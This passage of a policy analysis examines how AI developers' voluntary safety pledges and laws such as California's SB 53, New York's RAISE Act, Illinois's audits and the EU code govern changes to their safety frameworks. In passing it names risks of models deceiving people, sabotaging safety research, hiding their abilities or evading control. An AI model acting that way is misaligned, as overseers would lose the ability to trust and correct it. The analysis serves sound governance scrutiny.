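The Seoul text has outlasted a similar promise in Anthropic's own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic deleted its promise to pause, but five months later it still cited the Seoul commitments on its website, including in its description of the revised policy. This isn't an obvious contradiction, because the Seoul text lets each company set and change its own thresholds.

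### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. It labelled the release experimental and published no safety report with it. In mid-April, Google published a six-page model card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and tests. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google published more later that month.

In August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had said in the spring that it had not yet published a model card because the model was experimental. In response to the letter, it told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. The testers included Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the Safety Institute), but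 Google said the institute had received the model only after its release.

It is hard to prove that Google broke the Seoul commitments. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out their frameworks, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. It also lets companies withhold some sensitive commercial information.

The legislators would have had a better argument under the White House commitments, in which Google promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, "for all new significant model public releases within scope." Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within scope, and the commitments make no exception for experimental models that the public can use. But they don't require companies to publish the report on the day of release, so Google could still have argued that a report several weeks later was enough. A promise to publish before or alongside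 each release would have left much less room for that argument.

### The change of government in 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some companies to share safety test results with the government. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments survived. The companies had made those commitments themselves, so Trump could not revoke them.

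In 2023 the Biden White House asked AI companies for voluntary commitments and promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The next administration wanted to remove obstacles to American AI companies and had little reason to remind them of a pledge made to its predecessor. People of Color in Tech reports that several companies confirmed after the election that their AI commitments had not changed. From then on, though, outsiders such as the Midas Project did most of the public checking on whether companies kept them.

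Signed testing agreements seem to have survived the change of administration better than the 2023 commitments did. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but in July 2026 Anthropic reported that it was still working with the center on independent testing. These agreements probably lasted because people on both sides had the job of carrying them out, whereas no office had that job for the 2023 commitments.

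### The pledges of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was asking for pledges of its own. On June 2, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government and "trusted partners" up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the order specifies that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

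OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies discussed the finished framework at the White House on August 4 and agreed to it, according to Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House was still keeping the text secret in September.

Outsiders have not seen the framework's text, so they cannot check whether companies follow it. Wang and colleagues could read the promises they scored, though they had trouble scoring the vague ones. Nolan's sources said that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and does not clearly define which of these count as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk. It reportedly also limits how much a company's own staff can use a model during the review, which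 could be a real sacrifice for a company that relies on unreleased models in its own research.

Companies may have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the Commerce Department reportedly used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House considered its model a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

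If Ji and Thierer are right, companies will follow the framework mainly because of the government's powers under other laws. A later administration could then make the pledge much stricter, or let it lapse, without changing its wording.

On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate public pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent assessments, and have a board committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described it as a path toward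 self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions unanswered.

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, although it would be the obvious agency to act if a company advertised its commitment and secretly ignored it.

Anthropic signed five days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. It therefore had reasons unrelated to the text to seek better relations with the administration. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, were not among the six signatories.

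The joint commitment is not a regulation, so it does not end the 2023 commitments under their own terms. Five of the six companies have now made both pledges, and xAI has made only the new one. The promise of a board committee could last longer than the rest of the joint commitment. A company that writes the committee into its bylaws would have to amend them to abolish it, but it could abandon the other promises without a vote.

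## State and EU laws that require published safety frameworks

AI companies could let their White House and Seoul pledges lapse without telling anyone. Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. These laws make it harder for companies to break or change a promise secretly, but companies still decide most of what they promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for regulators and kept their better-known policies voluntary.

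### What SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law's text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework. Their main duties are as follows:

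1. Write a framework that describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally.
2. Publish the framework on the company's website and follow it.
3. Review it at least once a year, and publish any "material modification" with a justification within 30 days.
4. Publish a report by the time a new frontier model is released, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved.
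5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework, or about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out largely unsupervised, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law adds little to the limits in Pentagon contracts.

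A company that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not provide for a court order requiring the company to follow its framework.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company ran a particular test, so the attorney general may depend on employees for evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

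### Dropping a testing promise

Suppose a company's framework says, "An outside laboratory will test whether each new frontier model can help someone make biological weapons before the model is released." The tests take three weeks, and the company wants to release its models sooner. If it skipped the tests without changing the framework, it would violate SB 53.

The company can amend the framework instead. On March 1 it replaces the sentence with "We may consult outside experts where we consider it useful." SB 53 does not require a board vote, an official's approval or advance notice. The company has until March 31 to publish the new version and justify the change. "Outside testing delayed our releases" would probably be enough justification if true, because the law does not require a good reason.

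The company is also the first to judge whether it has to publish anything. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Removing the only outside test for a major danger would almost certainly be material, but cutting the company's own test from 500 questions to 400 might not be. If the company decided that a change was immaterial, the attorney general would have to find out about the change and disagree.

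The 30 days also allow a company to act on an amended framework before the public can see the change. If the company released a model on March 10 without the outside test, its website would still show the old promise. The company could argue that it had followed its framework as amended. The attorney general could reply that a company must follow the framework it has published, so the old promise applied until the new text replaced it. The law does not settle this question. However, the report that accompanies the model must disclose how far outsiders were involved, so an attentive reader could see on the day of release that the test was missing. Anthropic's own rule for its Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

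Once the company has published the change, it is free to release models without outside tests. It must still describe its approach to using third parties, but a statement such as "we may consult outside experts" would arguably meet that requirement.

SB 53's duty to give a reason would still have made some past revisions more transparent. If the law had applied in October 2024, for example, Anthropic would have had to justify widening the exception for rivals' conduct, which its change log did not mention.

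### How the other laws compare

The three state laws closely resemble each other, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works differently:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 for new models |
| Who needs one | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Companies that sign the code and have models with "systemic risk" |
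| After a material change | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a change log |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same | Fines for misleading the European Commission |
| Outside checks | Describe the approach | Describe it in detail | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
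| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The company in the example would find its vague new sentence harder to defend in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules.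 It could use them to require more detail.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as written shortly before final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

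The audits test companies against what *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls "their own standards". If a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every model, the auditor can look for the laboratory's reports, but a company that says only that it may consult experts complies even if it consults nobody. Audits therefore make precise promises more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. A New York State Senate bill would add a similar yearly check to the RAISE Act, but it is unclear whether the bill has advanced.

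The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with its rules on general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way. Unlike the state laws, the code sets a standard for the outcome. Signatories must use safeguards that ensure a model's systemic risks "are acceptable", according to a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). But each company largely defines acceptable risk for itself, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

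The EU's penalties are much larger. A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the public may see less of the framework, because companies send the full version to the AI Office and can publish a summary instead.

A large developer can hardly avoid the state laws by leaving one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, since developers operate their models nationwide. Because the laws are similar, a company can also easily write one document for all three.

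### The voluntary and the legal framework at each company

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and wrote that it serves as both the company's framework under California law and the public summary required by the EU code. Both companies kept their older policies.

OpenAI's two documents differ in several ways:

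| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Those, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
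| Models in the most dangerous tier | Stop development until there are adequate safeguards | No rule on stopping development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Testing by outsiders | Promised if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | Permitted: OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
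| Changes | OpenAI's leadership decides | The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days |

The group Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "a watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. This description is fair for the rules on stopping development and on internal models. The difference on outside testing is smaller than the group suggests, because OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework also depends on the company's own judgment. The newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger. Its rules for making changes are also better, although the committee receives material updates only "for oversight" and need not approve them.

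OpenAI also promises in the legal document not to deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough. Under SB 53, it must keep that promise as long as the sentence stays in the document. This comes close to a legally enforceable promise to hold back a dangerous model. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To enforce the promise, the attorney general would probably have to show that OpenAI had found the risk unacceptable or had not made the assessment it described.

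Anthropic's compliance framework also covers more risks than its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that in February 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework still covered all of these in July, when Anthropic described the two documents side by side. It also covered harmful manipulation, which Anthropic had not mentioned when it announced the framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not have removed them from the compliance framework as easily, although the law does not determine how much the company promises about them.

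Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* nor its SB 53 compliance framework is known to promise that outsiders will test every model. In the policy, Anthropic writes that it will "aim to subject" its Risk Reports to outside review. Version 3.0 required a review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now also demand a review. But a reviewer may check Anthropic's reasoning without testing the model. Anthropic did not mention outside testing when it announced its compliance framework, although SB 53 requires the framework to address the subject.

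Anthropic has often let outside groups, including METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States, test its models. Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use outside evaluators. It may prefer a rule that binds every company, for the same reason it dropped its promise to pause. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic could stop outside testing without breaking any general promise to continue it.

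### Whether enforceable promises become narrower

Critics worry most that companies will put their weakest promises in the document that regulators can enforce. A company risks a penalty if it breaks a precise promise such as "we will stop development", but almost none if it writes "we may seek advice". Not For Private Gain argues that leaving commitments out of the legal framework casts "serious doubt" on whether OpenAI still stands by them.

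In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". It also classified its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its promise to pause, as voluntary. Under that classification, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify removing the promise two months later. Anthropic explained its decision anyway, but another company could have deleted such a promise without giving a reason.

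Under SB 53, a court would probably let a company choose which document serves as its "frontier AI framework", as long as the document covers all the required subjects. The law requires a company to follow "a" framework, and does not clearly make every safety policy binding. The Responsible Scaling Policy is arguably also a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

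The companies say they need both documents because each has a different purpose. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it, and to stay focused on the dangers it considers most important. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and wrote in the newer document that the framework is meant to advance the science of managing them. The framework also doesn't depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, so it can cover a dangerous model below the legal threshold.

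These are reasonable arguments. If companies had to defend every sentence of every safety policy in court, they might publish only what the law required. OpenAI might then have deleted its rule on stopping development instead of keeping it in a voluntary document, where employees and critics can at least cite it.

But the companies could have put more of their existing promises in the legal documents and still kept their freedom to experiment. For example, OpenAI could have copied its conditional promise of outside testing word for word. That promise already lets OpenAI decide when testing is warranted, so neither competition nor scientific uncertainty explains why the company weakened the wording to "may".

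Before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks were already vague, so fear of penalties under SB 53 cannot explain most of the missing detail. The low scores may also reflect how young the field is compared with aviation.

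SB 53 partly covers voluntary policies too, because its ban on misleading statements applies to everything a frontier developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to follow its Preparedness Framework while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general could seek a penalty, even though OpenAI's legal framework is a different document. As with the federal ban on deception, OpenAI could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing the promise.

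### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk in cybersecurity, but the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

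OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the model. There, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) slightly weakens this defense. It describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution." But it also says that users can steer the model while it works, and a long coding task does not necessarily show the kind of autonomy that OpenAI meant. The public evidence does not settle whether the model should have had the safeguards.

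The good-faith exception would protect a reasonable statement by OpenAI that it had complied, but it would not excuse a failure to comply. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI could face a penalty even if it had honestly misunderstood its own rule. But because the rule is ambiguous, the court might reject that reading or impose a smaller penalty.

OpenAI's clarification also suggests that a company may be able to loosen an unclear rule by interpreting it on the day of a model's release, without calling the change a modification. The attorney general could argue that a new interpretation is a material modification, which the company must publish in the framework and justify. OpenAI could answer that it had only explained what the rule always meant.

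There has been no known official action over the release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still described the alleged violation only as something "some have claimed". The attorney general's later suit against OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework less than four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute may have encouraged OpenAI to write a more cautious document for regulators, but that is hard to establish because the company also needed to satisfy the EU code, and Anthropic had separated its documents before anyone made this allegation.

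### How governments revise the laws

New York weakened the RAISE Act before it could take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million the first time a company breaks the law and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also adopted California's revenue threshold, which reduced the number of developers with the most duties. The law will now take effect in January 2027 instead of March 2026, the original date Alston & Bird reported.

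New York revised the law much more openly than most companies revise their policies. The legislature published the amending bill before voting on it, and New York bills mark new text and bracket deleted text. But this bill repealed and replaced the whole article, so readers had to compare the old and new versions to find what had changed. Readers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had to do the same when the company rewrote the entire policy.

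In 2026, the EU also amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first of those duties would have begun, and after companies had spent years preparing for them. It did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models, which the code of practice covers.

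The federal government could override the state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike a law down or Congress to override it.

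SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a company to do something that its framework prohibited, the company could argue that the contract prevailed.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal for federal rules. The same week, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology explains that OpenAI's plan, which the company calls "reverse federalism", would write the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Anthropic also wants a federal transparency law. Congress does not appear to have passed the draft act or OpenAI's framework.

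A federal law could strengthen these promises by extending Illinois's audits to the whole country. It could also weaken them while still requiring companies to publish a framework, for example by replacing the audits with a company's own certificate of compliance. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks could stay on their websites unchanged, but no American law would specifically require the companies to follow them or explain why they had deleted a promise. The EU code would still cover the models they offer in Europe.
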